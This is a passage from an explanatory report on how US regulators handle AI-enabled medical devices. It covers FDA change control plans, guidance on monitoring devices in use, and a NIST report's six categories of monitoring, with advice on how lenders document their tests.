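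### Medical devices and NIST's work on monitoring

American medical-device rules deal with planned updates more directly. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and the performance it must maintain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective. A manufacturer could therefore get advance approval to retrain a model under set conditions. The FDA's August 2025 final guidance on what these plans should contain is not binding.

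Guidance on monitoring the devices in use is less settled. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime in January 2025, and its device centre plans to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reports. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the "B-list" of topics. The agency has also asked the public which performance measures, data sources and monitoring methods work in clinical use, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

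NIST's March 2026 report imposes no duties. In it, Rao and colleagues identify six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. None is named after bias, so an organisation that assigned one team to each category would still have to decide which team compares results between groups. The report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terms as "nascent", and it doesn't settle who should monitor a system or how often. A lender can't yet satisfy a regulator by pointing to an agreed standard, so it should record why it chose its tests and thresholds, what caused each alarm, and how it responded.
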